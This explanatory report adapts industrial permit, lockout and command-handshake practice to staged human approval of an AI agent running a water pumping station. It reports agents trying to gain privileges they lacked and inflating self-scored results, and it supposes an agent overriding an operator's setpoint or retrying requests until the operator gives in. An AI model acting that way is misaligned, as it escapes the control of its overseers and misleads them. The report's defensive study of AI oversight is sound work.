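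The permit failure explains the first explosion much better than the number of deaths. SPE attributes the scale of the disaster mainly to the contents of three high-pressure pipelines. The fire pumps were also in manual mode to protect divers, and nobody could reach them after the explosion. Even if someone had, blocked sprinklers would have limited the pumps' usefulness. A perfect permit system could have prevented this leak, but it would not have made the platform less vulnerable if another leak occurred.

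### How often permit systems fail or help

Piper Alpha shows how a permit system can fail, but not how often this happens. The broadest survey is in an HSE leaflet, *Permit-to-work systems*, which covers small and medium-sized chemical factories. About two-thirds of the permits did not adequately identify the hazards, and nearly half dealt poorly with isolation. Two-thirds of the companies were not checking their systems adequately. These figures are decades old, and they describe the quality of permits, not how many bad permits led to accidents. They do suggest that other sites had problems similar to Piper Alpha's.

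According to the trade magazine ISHN, compliance with the OSHA lockout rule prevents an estimated 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year. Any such figure depends on assumptions about how many accidents would have happened without the rule. Locks probably prevent many injuries, since a motor without power can't start, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

The evidence for permits is weaker still. A fair test would compare similar sites with and without them, but a company could not defend the risk of dropping permits for dangerous work to create a comparison group. Sites that adopt good permits probably also have better training and maintenance, so a lower accident rate would be hard to attribute to the permits. Their long use is evidence that they are practical, and the way they work gives good reason to think that they help, but neither provides a measurement that someone could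 apply to AI agents.

### What makes an owner more than a name

A named owner is the identified person who answers for a stage or a piece of equipment and can refuse or stop the work. Every permit at Piper Alpha had people responsible for it, but naming an owner adds protection only if that person has the competence, information, time and power to do the job.

Competence has to cover the particular equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence requires its sanctioning officers to have suitable knowledge and experience, and SLAC expects the custodian of a machine to understand all of its energy sources and isolation points. SLAC also tests the people who apply the locks. An assessor watches each worker carry out the procedure and withholds certification if the worker can't do it properly, which is a much stronger test than having the worker read the procedure and sign for it.

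The night shift at Piper Alpha may well have been competent, but it lacked information. Someone who approves the start of pump A needs to know about every unfinished job on the pump and its pipework, including other teams' jobs. HSE therefore recommends linking related permits and providing a display that shows staff which equipment is isolated or under maintenance. The display also has to be accurate. SLAC tells workers to speak up when they doubt the drawings they are using to plan a lockout.

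Permit issuers need time to check each job, which is easy to overlook because a rushed signature looks the same as a careful one. HSE warns of permit overload at the start of a shift, and suggests spreading the work out or providing more authorisers at busy times. If 12 crews want permits in the first half hour, a single issuer has two and a half minutes for each. That is enough time to read the form, but not to walk to a pump, check the isolation and walk back.

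The UK Ministry of Defence gives its sanctioning officer authority to refuse, withdraw or close a permit, but that authority may be of little use if exercising it would lose her the goodwill of her manager. When pump B failed, anyone who wanted to keep pump A out of service would have had to hold up production on a suspicion. Lockout handles this pressure unusually well because even the most junior fitter on the site can keep a pump stopped by leaving his lock on the breaker, without having to persuade anyone first.

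A site must also settle who owns each piece of equipment before a dispute arises. At SLAC, the equipment owner designates a custodian or fills the role themselves, and a senior director resolves disagreements about ownership. Without such a rule, two departments can each assume that the other is checking.

A site can get some idea of whether its owners have real power from how often they refuse requests. An issuer who has approved 2,000 requests in a row may work with excellent planners, or she may have learned that refusing causes trouble. A supervisor could find out which by occasionally submitting a request with a deliberate fault, while making sure that no work can start on it.

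### The moral crumple zone

Critics of human oversight worry more about what happens to owners after an accident than about their failure to stop it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human, despite having only limited control, can absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

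One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control of it. Elish does not deny that people made mistakes in these cases. She argues that designers and managers had shaped what the operators and pilots could see and how much practice they had, yet public accounts concentrated on the last people to touch the controls.

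An agent with staged approval could reproduce this pattern. Suppose the operator at the pumping station approves a stage in which the agent swaps the two pumps, and the agent does it in an order that sends a pressure surge into the main. The approval form names her, but not the vendor that trained the model or the manager who gave her 50 approvals a shift. A company might prefer this arrangement to an agent that acts alone, because it cheaply supplies someone to blame.

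Supporters of staged approval can reply that this is an argument against sham ownership. An operator who understands the stage, can see the state of the plant, has time to check it and can refuse without penalty has real control, and it is fair to hold her responsible for how she uses it. If any of these conditions is missing, whoever failed to provide it should be held responsible. Permit records can help show whether the conditions were met if they include, along with her signature, the information she received and how many other requests she had waiting. The Piper Alpha inquiry is an encouraging precedent because Cullen looked beyond the people who restarted the pump and criticised the managers who had tolerated a bad system. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), his report found that the company had not trained people well enough to make its permits effective.

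This reply is incomplete, because few accidents lead to a judicial inquiry lasting 180 days. After a burst main or a damaged pump, a company is more likely to investigate itself, and it has a strong incentive to conclude that the operator had the time and information she needed. The conditions for real ownership therefore protect her only if someone checks beforehand that they are met. Staged approval also requires more signatures, and each one can be used to blame the person who signed. A site would do better to use a few stages, rather than dozens, so that owners can properly examine what they sign.

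### What an agent scheme can copy, and what needs a body

Much of the permit procedure doesn't depend on who carries out the work. A scheme for agents would need to copy at least these features:

- The approval names the equipment, the work and an expiry time, and anything else needs a new approval.
- The approver signs only after someone has checked the actual state of the plant.
- Whoever asks for the work cannot also approve it.
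- One register shows every live or suspended job on the same equipment, whichever team it belongs to.
- Suspended work keeps the equipment out of use until someone has checked it.
- A report that the work is finished does not return the equipment to service without a separate check.
- Whatever blocks an unapproved action lies beyond the reach of the actor it blocks, and only the person who set the block can lift it, apart from a narrow exception agreed in advance.
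- Someone who doesn't use the procedure inspects it regularly. OSHA requires such an inspection of lockout procedures at least once a year.

Other features work because the worker can be injured. The fitter has a strong reason to verify the isolation, since he is about to put his hand in the pump. His signature accepting the hazards on the permit is credible because he may be hurt if he has misunderstood them. An agent can generate a sentence accepting the same hazards, but a mistake does not injure it. Its acceptance adds no protection, so a person or an independent check has to take over that step.

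A person can also be in only one place at a time. The fitter carries the only key to his lock, and OSHA's exception allowing someone else to remove it depends on whether he is at the facility. Software credentials are easy to copy, and several instances of an agent can run at once, so "the agent has left the site" has no clear meaning unless someone defines which sessions and credentials have to end.

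The main difference is that lockout makes equipment safe by removing its energy, while an agent needs the equipment energised to operate it. A lock on P-101's breaker can keep an agent from running the pump, but it can't help the agent run the pump safely. OSHA's rule also generally excludes normal production operations, which are the ones an agent would take over.

The closest match to an agent's approved stage is the rule's procedure for testing equipment partway through a repair. Workers clear away their tools, move everyone out of the area, remove the locks, energise the machine and run the test. If the repair has to continue, they first isolate the machine and lock it again. During the test, people rely on the order of the steps and the limited time the machine has power. An agent's stage would likewise have a check before it, a short period in which the agent can act, and a return to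 a blocked state afterwards.

The people in danger may also be away from the site. If an agent sets PIC-12 to 9.5 bar, water comes through ceilings across town, and the residents have no way to lock out the equipment. The named owner has to refuse on their behalf, although the owner's own safety doesn't depend on the decision as the fitter's does. The fitter can keep his existing protection as long as the site never accepts an agent's software block in place of his lock on the breaker.

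## How control is handed over and commands are confirmed

Permits and locks determine who may work on P-101 and when, but they don't cover what happens when one person tells another to open a breaker or when the operator passes control of the station to someone else. Several industries use a handshake for this, in which both sides must confirm before a command takes effect or control changes hands. Handshakes differ mainly in which mistake they catch and what happens when one side doesn't answer.

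### Repeating an instruction back

Grid operators still give important orders by telephone. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, a standard from the body that sets reliability rules for North American grids, requires three-part communication whenever one person gives another a spoken operating instruction. If a control room tells a field operator to open breaker 4, he repeats the instruction, in his own words if he likes. The control room then confirms that he has it right or gives the instruction again, and the exchange is complete only when he hears the confirmation.

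If the person receiving a command doesn't answer or doesn't understand it, the control room must take "an alternative action". The standard doesn't specify the action, which might be calling someone else or using a different breaker.

Repeating an instruction back catches misheard numbers and confused names. NERC also requires companies to specify when an instruction must include a time and what to call the equipment where networks meet. SnoPUD's *Communications*, part of the US utility's switching manual, adds that both people must identify themselves, which catches a call to the wrong person. None of this reliably catches a bad instruction. If the control room says breaker 4 but needs breaker 5, the field operator will repeat "breaker 4", and at best someone will notice the mistake on hearing it again.

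FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*, the US energy regulator's order approving the standard, also highlights the standard's requirements for training and annual assessment. People are most tempted to skip the routine in an emergency, and NERC treats skipping it then as a violation even if no harm follows. NERC is more lenient when an instruction goes to many people at once, requiring the sender to verify only that at least one of them received it. That check would be too weak for an agent changing setpoints at 20 pumping stations, because the agent would need confirmation from all 20.

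### Select, then operate

Machines can use a similar exchange. DNP3 is a protocol that electricity companies use to command remote equipment, usually through a remote terminal unit (RTU), which does much the same job as the PLC at the pumping station. In a sequence called select-before-operate, the messages run as follows:

1. The control system sends a select request that names an output and an action, such as opening breaker 4.
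2. The RTU checks that it can perform the action and replies. The breaker doesn't move yet.
3. The control system sends an operate request that matches the selection.
4. The RTU opens the breaker if the request arrives in time, and reports the result.

Schneider Electric's *Configure the DNP3-Specific Control Properties on DNP3 Output Points* explains that its software must receive a valid reply to the select before it sends the operate. According to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), the RTU holds the time limit for the operate, the operate must be the next request after the select, and an RTU can handle only one such sequence at a time. *DNP Ethernet Protocol Settings*, from the manual for a GE protection relay, gives a limit of 10 seconds. If the operate never comes, the selection lapses and the breaker stays as it was.

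The sequence catches garbled or misdirected messages, and commands that a slow network delivers too late. The replies also show what went wrong. Elipse, which makes software for communicating with such devices, lists separate codes for an operate command that arrived too late, an operate command with no select command before it, and a hardware fault. IEC 61850, a newer family of standards for substations, offers the same two steps, and one version of the sequence adds a final message reporting whether the equipment reached the commanded position.

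Neither protocol requires a person between the two steps. Schneider Electric's software sends both messages itself, and an agent's script could do the same in a fraction of a second. If an operator had to approve the command between the steps, she would have only 10 seconds, which is very little time to check anything. AVEVA's software also stops polling the RTU while a selection is pending, so the data on her screen would become out of date while she was deciding. She therefore has to approve a stage before the selection is sent, and select-before-operate can then check that the right device received the right command.

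A site also has to disable commands that bypass the select-before-operate handshake. DNP3 offers a "direct operate" command that needs no selection, and a variant that doesn't request an acknowledgement. The GE relay accepts both, so if the site leaves them enabled, a client can operate the relay without the handshake.

The pumping station's Modbus connection has no select step. The gateway could imitate one by holding a requested write, showing it to the operator and releasing it only after a second message. This check would exist only in the gateway, so the PLC would still carry out any command that reached it by another route.

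### One controller at a time for an aircraft

An airliner on a long flight passes through the areas of several air traffic control units, many of which exchange typed messages with the crew by data link. Receiving clearances from two units at once would put the crew in danger. The *Global Operational Data Link Document (GOLD)* (2013), an international guide to these links, explains that the aircraft's equipment prevents this by allowing only one active connection, although it can hold two. Only the ground unit with the active connection, called the current data authority, can exchange these messages with the crew.

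A transfer normally happens in this order:

1. The current data authority sends the aircraft a message naming the next unit.
2. It arranges for that unit to receive the aircraft's details.
3. The next unit asks to connect. The aircraft checks that this is the unit named in step 1, then accepts the connection as inactive.
4. Near the boundary, the current authority sends a termination request. The aircraft ends that connection and activates the waiting one.

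If the next unit sends a clearance too early, the aircraft rejects it with the message "NOT CURRENT DATA AUTHORITY". The handshake works even when two controllers both believe they are in charge, because the aircraft makes the check.

The aviation handover procedure works less well when the next unit hasn't connected by step 4. The aircraft then loses its data link altogether, and the first unit whose connection request reaches it becomes the new authority. Crews can tolerate this because they still have voice radio. At the pumping station, the same rule would let whichever agent connected first take over, so the gateway should return control to the operator instead.

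GOLD also describes aircraft that don't notify the new unit when its connection becomes active, so that unit may have to wait for a message from the crew or the previous unit to find out. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) kept the same transfer sequence in its own 2017 manual. ICAO's *Update on the GOLD Manual Second Edition and Key Changes* (2026) gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for a new edition.

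The water company could use this design to hand PIC-12 to an agent overnight. The operator would name the agent's session in the gateway. The agent would then connect and could read the pressure, but the gateway would reject its writes until the operator released control. After that, the gateway would notify both sides and reject her ordinary writes until she took control back. She should be able to do so without the agent's consent.

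### A record on each side of a boundary

Sometimes the danger comes from equipment that another company controls. Suppose an electricity distribution company wants to repair its end of a high-voltage line whose far end belongs to the national transmission network. A lock on the distribution company's breaker won't stop someone energising the line from the far end. National Grid's *The Grid Code* (2012) deals with this in England and Wales through a Record of Inter-System Safety Precautions, or RISSP.

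Each company must have a safety coordinator available at all times. The coordinator who needs protection (the requesting coordinator) contacts the implementing coordinator at the other company, and each confirms that they are authorised for the role. They agree where the precautions will go and record this in both companies' safety logs. The implementing side then isolates the line, typically by locking a switch open, hanging a caution notice on it and putting the key in a key safe. Where practical, the requester's on-site representative keeps the safe's key. Each coordinator signs a copy of the record, and both copies have the same numbered sections so that the coordinators can compare them line by line over the telephone.

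If the implementing coordinator doesn't answer, there is no record and the work can't start. If the requesting coordinator later stops responding, the locks stay on, because removing them requires a separate cancellation procedure. National Grid's *Operating Code 8A*, a later revision of the same rules, keeps that procedure.

The record catches the mistake of energising a line that looks idle from the far end. It also makes two jobs harder to confuse, because every record has a serial number with a location prefix, and National Grid checks whether a proposed prefix is confusingly similar to an existing one.

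The companies must also approve each other's local isolation rules before they connect their networks. A company that later tightens its rules only has to inform the other, but it needs the other's approval to relax them. A similar arrangement would suit an agent well, because the operator could restrict the agent's permissions on her own at any time but would need a second person to expand them.

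The key is harder to replace. If the town's main joins a neighbouring company's, an agent on one side must not be able to remove a precaution that protects a crew on the other. The coordinators should therefore remain people, and the crew should keep a physical lock even if the two companies also share software locks.

### Local or remote

The simplest rule of precedence is a switch on the equipment's own panel. When P-101's switch is set to "local", a fitter can start and stop the pump from the panel, and commands from the control room have no effect. When it is set to "remote", the control room is in charge. The switch prevents conflicting commands, so nobody has to confirm anything. The person beside the pump controls the switch, which makes sense because he can see the pump and it can injure him. The fitter still needs a lock before opening the pump.

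The switch can't put the operator ahead of an agent, because both reach the PLC through the gateway and so count as remote. The gateway would need its own selector, with one position for the operator and another for the agent.

People also forget to turn switches back. If a fitter leaves P-102 in local after a job, an agent's command to start it will do nothing. The gateway should check the switch before a stage begins, and the agent should treat "local" as a refusal, not as a fault to work around.

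### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and gives the crew instructions to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the two systems give opposite instructions.

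BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, reconstructs the collision. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew received their TCAS instruction at 21:34:56 UTC and began descending about two seconds later. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and kept descending. At 21:35:19 the 757's crew reported their TCAS descent to Zurich, and 13 seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* records 69 deaths on the Tupolev and 2 on the 757.

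Each crew was following an instruction from a legitimate source. Read-back would not have helped, because the Tupolev's crew did what the controller told them to do. They lacked a clear rule about which source took priority. BFU found the rules on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory", and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted ICAO's ambiguous regulations differently.

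The danger came from the two crews following different rules. Either rule would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev would have climbed if both had obeyed TCAS, and if both had obeyed the controller, the 757 would have stayed level and the Tupolev, on its recorded descent, would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it.

Besides the failure over precedence, BFU criticised managers in Zurich who had for years tolerated a single controller working at quiet times of night while the other rested. People already knew that controllers and TCAS could give conflicting instructions. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the aircraft collided, describes an earlier case in which a controller's instruction was the opposite of the TCAS one, and urges crews to follow TCAS. ICAO now also says crews should follow TCAS, according to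 Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written by a pilot.

A milder version could easily happen at the pumping station. Suppose an agent is holding PIC-12 at 7.6 bar to cut leakage, and the operator raises it to 8.6 bar because the fire service needs water. Both writes are valid, and the PLC keeps whichever arrived last. Five minutes later the agent finds the pressure above its target and lowers it again, while the operator is on the phone and assumes her setting is still in place.

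The site has to fix the order of priority in advance. A sensible order would put the safety system and interlocks first, then the person at the local panel, then the operator at the screen, and the agent last. Whoever is overridden also needs to know at once. When the operator overrides the agent, the gateway should refuse the agent's next write and end its stage, because an agent that only gets a failed write may try again.

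### What an agent's read-back is worth

When a field operator repeats an instruction correctly, he shows that he understood it, and he is also the one who will operate the breaker. A language model's read-back is weaker evidence because the model generates its description of an action and the command that performs it as separate outputs, and nothing guarantees that they match.

An agent might correctly read back an instruction to raise PIC-12 to 8.4 bar and still send the wrong value. A basic Modbus register holds a whole number, so the PLC might store pressure in hundredths of a bar and expect 840. If the agent sends 84, PIC-12 receives a target of 0.84 bar and starts closing the valve to the town. NERC lets people repeat an instruction in their own words, and a good paraphrase from a person suggests that they have thought about it. Language models paraphrase fluently whether or not the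 right command follows, so a fluent paraphrase should add very little to an operator's trust in an agent.

The confirmation therefore has to come from the gateway or the device. In GOLD, a crew asked to report when it is maintaining a new altitude first replies "WILCO", meaning that it will comply. This reply closes the exchange technically, but the exchange stays open operationally until the crew reports that the aircraft is maintaining the altitude.

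An agent's promise to act, like the WILCO, is only a statement of intent. Before sending a write, the gateway should decode the actual command and show the operator "PIC-12 setpoint: 8.0 to 0.84 bar", which she would refuse. The gateway also has to send the same command that she approves, and cryptographic binding can help ensure this. Afterwards, the gateway should read the setpoint back from the PLC and check that the measured pressure follows. The pressure check matters because the stored setpoint, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, shows only what the equipment is supposed to do.

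A correct read-back from the agent is not a sufficient reason to proceed, but the read-back is still worth keeping because it can expose misunderstandings that no device can detect. Suppose the operator asks the agent to swap the duty and standby pumps without letting the pressure fall, and the agent replies that it will stop P-101 and then start P-102. Both commands are valid, and the gateway would accurately confirm each one while the town lost pressure. Only the stated plan shows, before anything moves, that the agent has the order wrong, and an error in the read-back is a very good reason to stop.

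A site would want both read-back and a gateway check that compares each command with the approved plan, because they catch different errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent misunderstands 50 of 1,000 instructions, and its stated plan reveals 40 of those errors. In another 20 cases it states the right plan but sends a different command. Read-back alone would catch 40 of the 70 errors. The gateway check would catch the 20 mismatched commands, leaving 10 misunderstandings undetected. A site could measure its own rates by running the agent on a simulator and comparing its plans with the commands that follow. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

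The operator can also make the read-back harder to fake by asking for information that wasn't in her instruction, such as the pressure the agent expects after a minute and the reading that would make it stop. The agent has to work these out, whereas it could copy 8.4 bar from her request. If it predicts 8.4 bar and the sensor still shows 8.0 after a minute, the gateway should block further writes until she has found out why.

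## A staged authorisation scheme for an AI agent

A read-back and a gateway check can confirm one command. Changing over two pumps takes several, and between commands someone has to decide whether the plant is ready for the next one. The scheme in the table divides an agent's work into six stages, combining the permit's signatures, the lock's veto and the handshake's confirmations. The times are illustrative.

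| Stage | Named owner | Evidence the owner sees | Expiry | Stop condition | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Control engineer | List of data the agent can read, and by what route | 90 days | The agent tries to read anything else | Read access ends at expiry |
| Propose | Shift operator | Planned steps, reasons, live readings, other jobs on the same equipment | 1 hour | A reading behind the plan fails or changes | The proposal lapses |
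| Rehearse in simulation | Process engineer | Simulated readings, including a run in which something fails | When the plan, the agent or the plant changes | The simulation reaches an alarm or trip | The agent cannot request live action |
| Act within approved limits | Shift operator | Range, step size, rate and fallback value | A stated time within the shift | A reading leaves its range, or the operator takes over | The agent's writes stop and the fallback applies |
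| Change the state of equipment | Shift operator | The exact command and the equipment's present condition | 5 minutes, one command | Any precondition fails | The equipment stays as it is |
| Hand back | Whoever takes over the equipment | Every write made, the present state, unfinished work | Open until someone accepts | The agent's list differs from the gateway's log | The agent loses write access anyway, and the supervisor gets an alert |

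The fourth stage covers small moves that an opposite move can undo, such as trimming PIC-12. The fifth covers starting a pump, changing an operating mode, widening an alarm limit and moving a setpoint outside the approved range.

If nobody answers, the agent never gains authority. But the plant may then stay for a long time in the condition the last stage left it in, so each stage has to end in a condition that is safe to leave alone. A station can run two pumps together for hours, although this wastes electricity, but it can't go long with neither pump running.

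### A pump changeover

This example, including its people, times and readings, is invented. Pump P-101 has a leaking shaft seal, and the maintenance supervisor wants the pump out of service this afternoon. PIC-12 is at 7.5 bar and must reach 8.0 bar before evening demand. The day shift ends at 14:00.

At 12:40 the agent reads the station's data and the register of open jobs. There is no live or suspended permit on P-102, and the pump's local switch is set to remote. Ten minutes later the agent proposes to start P-102, raise PIC-12 in five moves of 0.1 bar, stop P-101 after P-102 has run for half an hour, and hand P-101 over for maintenance. The day operator notices that the plan leaves the town with no standby pump. She accepts it on condition that a hired diesel pump is on site before anyone isolates P-101.

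The process engineer then runs the plan on a simulator. Pressure peaks at 7.8 bar when P-102 starts and dips to 7.7 bar when P-101 stops. He also simulates P-102 failing just after P-101 stops, and the pressure collapses within 20 seconds. He adds a line to the plan to keep P-101 ready to restart for ten minutes before the electrician opens its breaker.

At 13:20 the day operator approves one command, "start P-102". The gateway sends it and confirms from the motor current that the pump is working under load. At 13:30 she authorises the agent to adjust the PIC-12 setpoint between 7.5 and 8.0 bar until 13:50, by no more than 0.1 bar every two minutes. If the measured pressure differs from the setpoint by more than 0.2 bar for 30 seconds, the agent's writes stop and the setpoint returns to 7.5 bar. The agent makes five writes without asking again, and PIC-12 is at 8.0 bar by 13:40.

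At 13:52, the agent requests approval to stop P-101. The day operator is writing her handover notes and doesn't answer, so the request lapses at 13:57 and both pumps keep running. When her shift ends at 14:00, every approval she has given expires, and the agent has read-only access.

She tells the evening operator what the agent has done and what remains, including the leaking seal. He looks at both pumps and accepts the open task under his name at 14:10. His acceptance doesn't reinstate her approvals. If he had declined, the task would have closed and the agent would have had to propose it again.

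At 14:15 the agent repeats its request to stop P-101. The evening operator sees that P-102's motor bearing has reached 74 °C and is still warming, although it usually settles near 60 °C. The plan sets the bearing's limit at 80 °C, so the step is allowed, but he refuses it because of the trend and records the reason. The gateway then blocks further requests to stop P-101 until he reopens the task, so the agent cannot keep asking until he gives in. A technician finds a dust sheet over the motor's air intake. By 15:05 the bearing is at 61 °C and steady.

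He reopens the task and approves the stop at 15:10. The gateway checks P-102 and the pressure again before it sends the command. The pressure dips to 7.8 bar and recovers within half a minute.

After the ten-minute wait, the agent lists its seven writes and the gateway compares them with its own log. The evening operator takes back control of both pumps and PIC-12, and the gateway removes the agent's write access to all three. Once the diesel pump is in place, the operator issues the permit, the electrician opens P-101's breaker, and the fitter applies his lock and tries the start button. When the fitter has finished, P-101 returns to service through the permit's hand-back procedure, and the agent needs a new approval to start it.

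The operators approved three requests and refused one. Approving each write separately would have taken seven approvals, so the stages saved little work, though they would have saved more if PIC-12 had needed 50 small moves. P-101 stopped 78 minutes later than the agent first requested, mostly because of a warm bearing that the agent's plan did not account for.

### Attaching the authority to the command

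The pumping station's gateway has to match each command to the approval that covers it. Morrison (2026) proposes in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* that each command from an agent carry its authority with it. The document is an Internet-Draft of July 2026, a working paper that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no standing as a standard and expires in January 2027.

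Morrison calls the attached record a Command Authority Envelope. It is a signed set of statements, unlike an operating envelope, which is a set of limits. It can hold five "bindings":

- **Agent identity:** which software sent the command.
- **Principal:** the person, or the organisation acting through a person, on whose authority the agent acts.
- **Consent grant:** that principal's permission for a specific action on a specific asset. It has an expiry, and the principal can revoke it at will.
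- **Resolution receipt:** a lasting record that an identified human decided on this action at the time it mattered.
- **Audit record:** an append-only entry that lets someone later work out who did what, when and under which permission.

The number of bindings a command needs depends on its risk class.

| Risk class | In the pump changeover | What the command must carry |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reading P-102's bearing temperature | Agent identity and audit record, if the site requires an envelope for reads |
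| Adjust | Moving PIC-12 from 7.9 to 8.0 bar within the approved range | Everything except the receipt, which Morrison recommends |
| State-change | Stopping P-101 | All five |

The gateway must refuse a command if a required binding is missing, expired or revoked, or if it cannot check one, for instance because the network is down. The same rule would be dangerous for a safety system, so Morrison forbids any authorisation check from preventing or delaying a safety function. When the main reaches 10 bar, the trip stops both pumps even if every approval server is offline.

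That exemption does not apply to the agent. If it calculates that P-102 is overheating and tries to stop the pump, its command is still a state change and needs a human decision, because P-102 may be the town's only running pump. If a hot bearing requires an automatic stop, an engineer should add a dedicated trip for it.

Under the draft, each site assigns actions to classes using its own hazard analysis, so a careless site could classify a pump stop as an adjustment. Morrison also accepts that an attacker who blocks the checks can make the gateway refuse valid commands, and that a compromised agent with a valid grant can do anything the grant covers. The draft doesn't specify how to carry the envelope over particular control protocols, and Morrison reports no interoperable implementations. The pumping station couldn't install the scheme today, but it could use the five bindings as a checklist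 for what its gateway should record.

### Approvals in working systems

People have already built parts of such a scheme, mostly at research facilities. The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations, and losing its beam causes a delay of at least 30 minutes. Its control room uses an agent built on the software framework Osprey (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). The agent writes a complete plan before it uses any tool, and a person can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Analysis runs in a read-only mode, and at this facility an operator has to approve all write access to the control system. The software saves the agent's state while it waits for an answer, so that it can resume where it stopped.

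Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) report one experiment in detail in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*. A user asked the agent to move a set of magnets from their widest gap to their narrowest and back, measuring the beam's size at 30 points along the way. The measurement took about an hour. Preparing it took a few minutes, whereas an expert would have needed several hours. Hellert and colleagues call this a gain of two orders of magnitude, which is near the upper limit of what those times support. They don't report how many plans operators rejected or how many scripts contained errors. The experiment is good evidence that approval steps can fit into real control-room work, but it is little evidence of how well operators check what they approve.

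One approval at the accelerator can also cover many actions. The agent writes a script for the whole scan, and a scan with 30 points in each direction requires roughly 60 gap settings per magnet device. The approver has to understand what a loop of code will do, which is harder than reading "start P-102".

At a chemistry laboratory in Toronto, each approval covered still more. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose which of 28 reaction samples to inject into an analytical instrument. For each campaign, a researcher approved the objective, the measure of success, the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted samples. A separate switch enabled execution, and an emergency stop overrode both the approval and the switch. The agent submitted 13 samples during the longest stretch without a message from the researcher,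 which lasted nearly eight and a half hours.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main room, and software checks refused or deferred 12 requests. In one case, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled execution, then posted the request for the researcher to review. The others were repeated requests, duplicate campaigns, samples already in the queue, and clashes over a busy instrument. A gateway at a pumping station would also need to catch ordinary mistakes like these.

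The approval step itself was easier to get around. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record without passing through approval. No harm followed, and the campaign used only 20 injections. A site that doesn't give its operators a quick way to amend an approval should expect them to bypass approval in the same way under pressure.

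Osprey has a related weakness, because users can change its approval settings during a session by typing a short command. A site that relies on a hold point would have to lock those settings. At the Advanced Photon Source, an accelerator near Chicago, one connector between agents and instruments deliberately leaves approval to the agent software. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, warn that agent software without an approval step will move hardware with no review. This can happen if the team responsible for each layer assumes that another layer asks the operator for approval.

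Liu and colleagues never used the emergency stop during the physical campaign. The stop blocks new submissions and prevents the agent from resuming, but it lets an injection already under way finish, which suits a chemistry instrument. At the pumping station, an equivalent stop would leave P-102 running, so the site would have to decide separately what each piece of equipment should do when the stop is used.

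Microsoft gives its agents much less authority over the network that connects its data centres. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents there can read from network devices but cannot write to them. To make a change, an agent hands it to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Some changes need elevated access that lasts at most eight hours. Riskier production changes need approval from several people, and agents cannot start that process, "regardless of their functional correctness history".

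Malik and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, report no unauthorised writes in eight months and 47 blocked attempts to gain extra privileges. The design nearly guarantees the first result, since the agents have no permission to write to the devices concerned. That result also leaves out authorised changes that turned out to be mistakes. The blocked attempts are more informative because they show that agents on a working system do try to gain permissions they lack.

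Under Microsoft's rule, the evening operator would have to raise the request to stop P-101 himself. This would be somewhat less convenient, but it would prevent an agent from overwhelming him with requests. Microsoft's arrangement also requires agents to act under the authority of a person with an active session, which Malik and colleagues say can cause problems with incidents after hours. The pumping station could adopt playbooks more easily. An engineer would write and test one routine for starting P-102, and the agent could request that routine but not assemble its own.

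### Moving an agent up or down

The six stages divide up a single job, but a site also has to decide the highest stage an agent may request. Du and colleagues recommend starting with read-only access, then adding proposals that people can review, and only then allowing selected procedures to run. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, also recommends that organisations first limit an agent to giving advice, and that they keep a tested way to return to manual control whenever they expand its authority. Neither source compares sites that followed its recommendations with sites that didn't.

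At the pumping station, two people should have to agree before an agent moves up a stage: the owner of the equipment and an engineer whose budget and targets don't depend on the agent's success. The vendor may supply evidence but should have no vote. Each approval should cover one version of the agent, one kind of action and one piece of equipment, so a good record on PIC-12 doesn't let the agent stop pumps.

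The record of the agent's performance should come from the gateway's log and the plant's measurements, and someone other than the agent should judge it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents inflated their results when they could score their own work, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data.

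It should also show who corrected whom. Luthra and colleagues kept every message between one scientist and a team of agents during three X-ray experiments. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions used another participant's input. A language model did most of the classifying and people checked samples, so the percentages are approximate. They still suggest that a team's good result may be weak evidence about any one member.

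Requests that the operator refuses or edits have to count against the agent. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, and the operator refuses three that would have caused trouble. The plant's history would contain no harmful writes, but the agent's error rate would be 1.5%. If the site ignored the refusals, it would discover this only after removing the operator.

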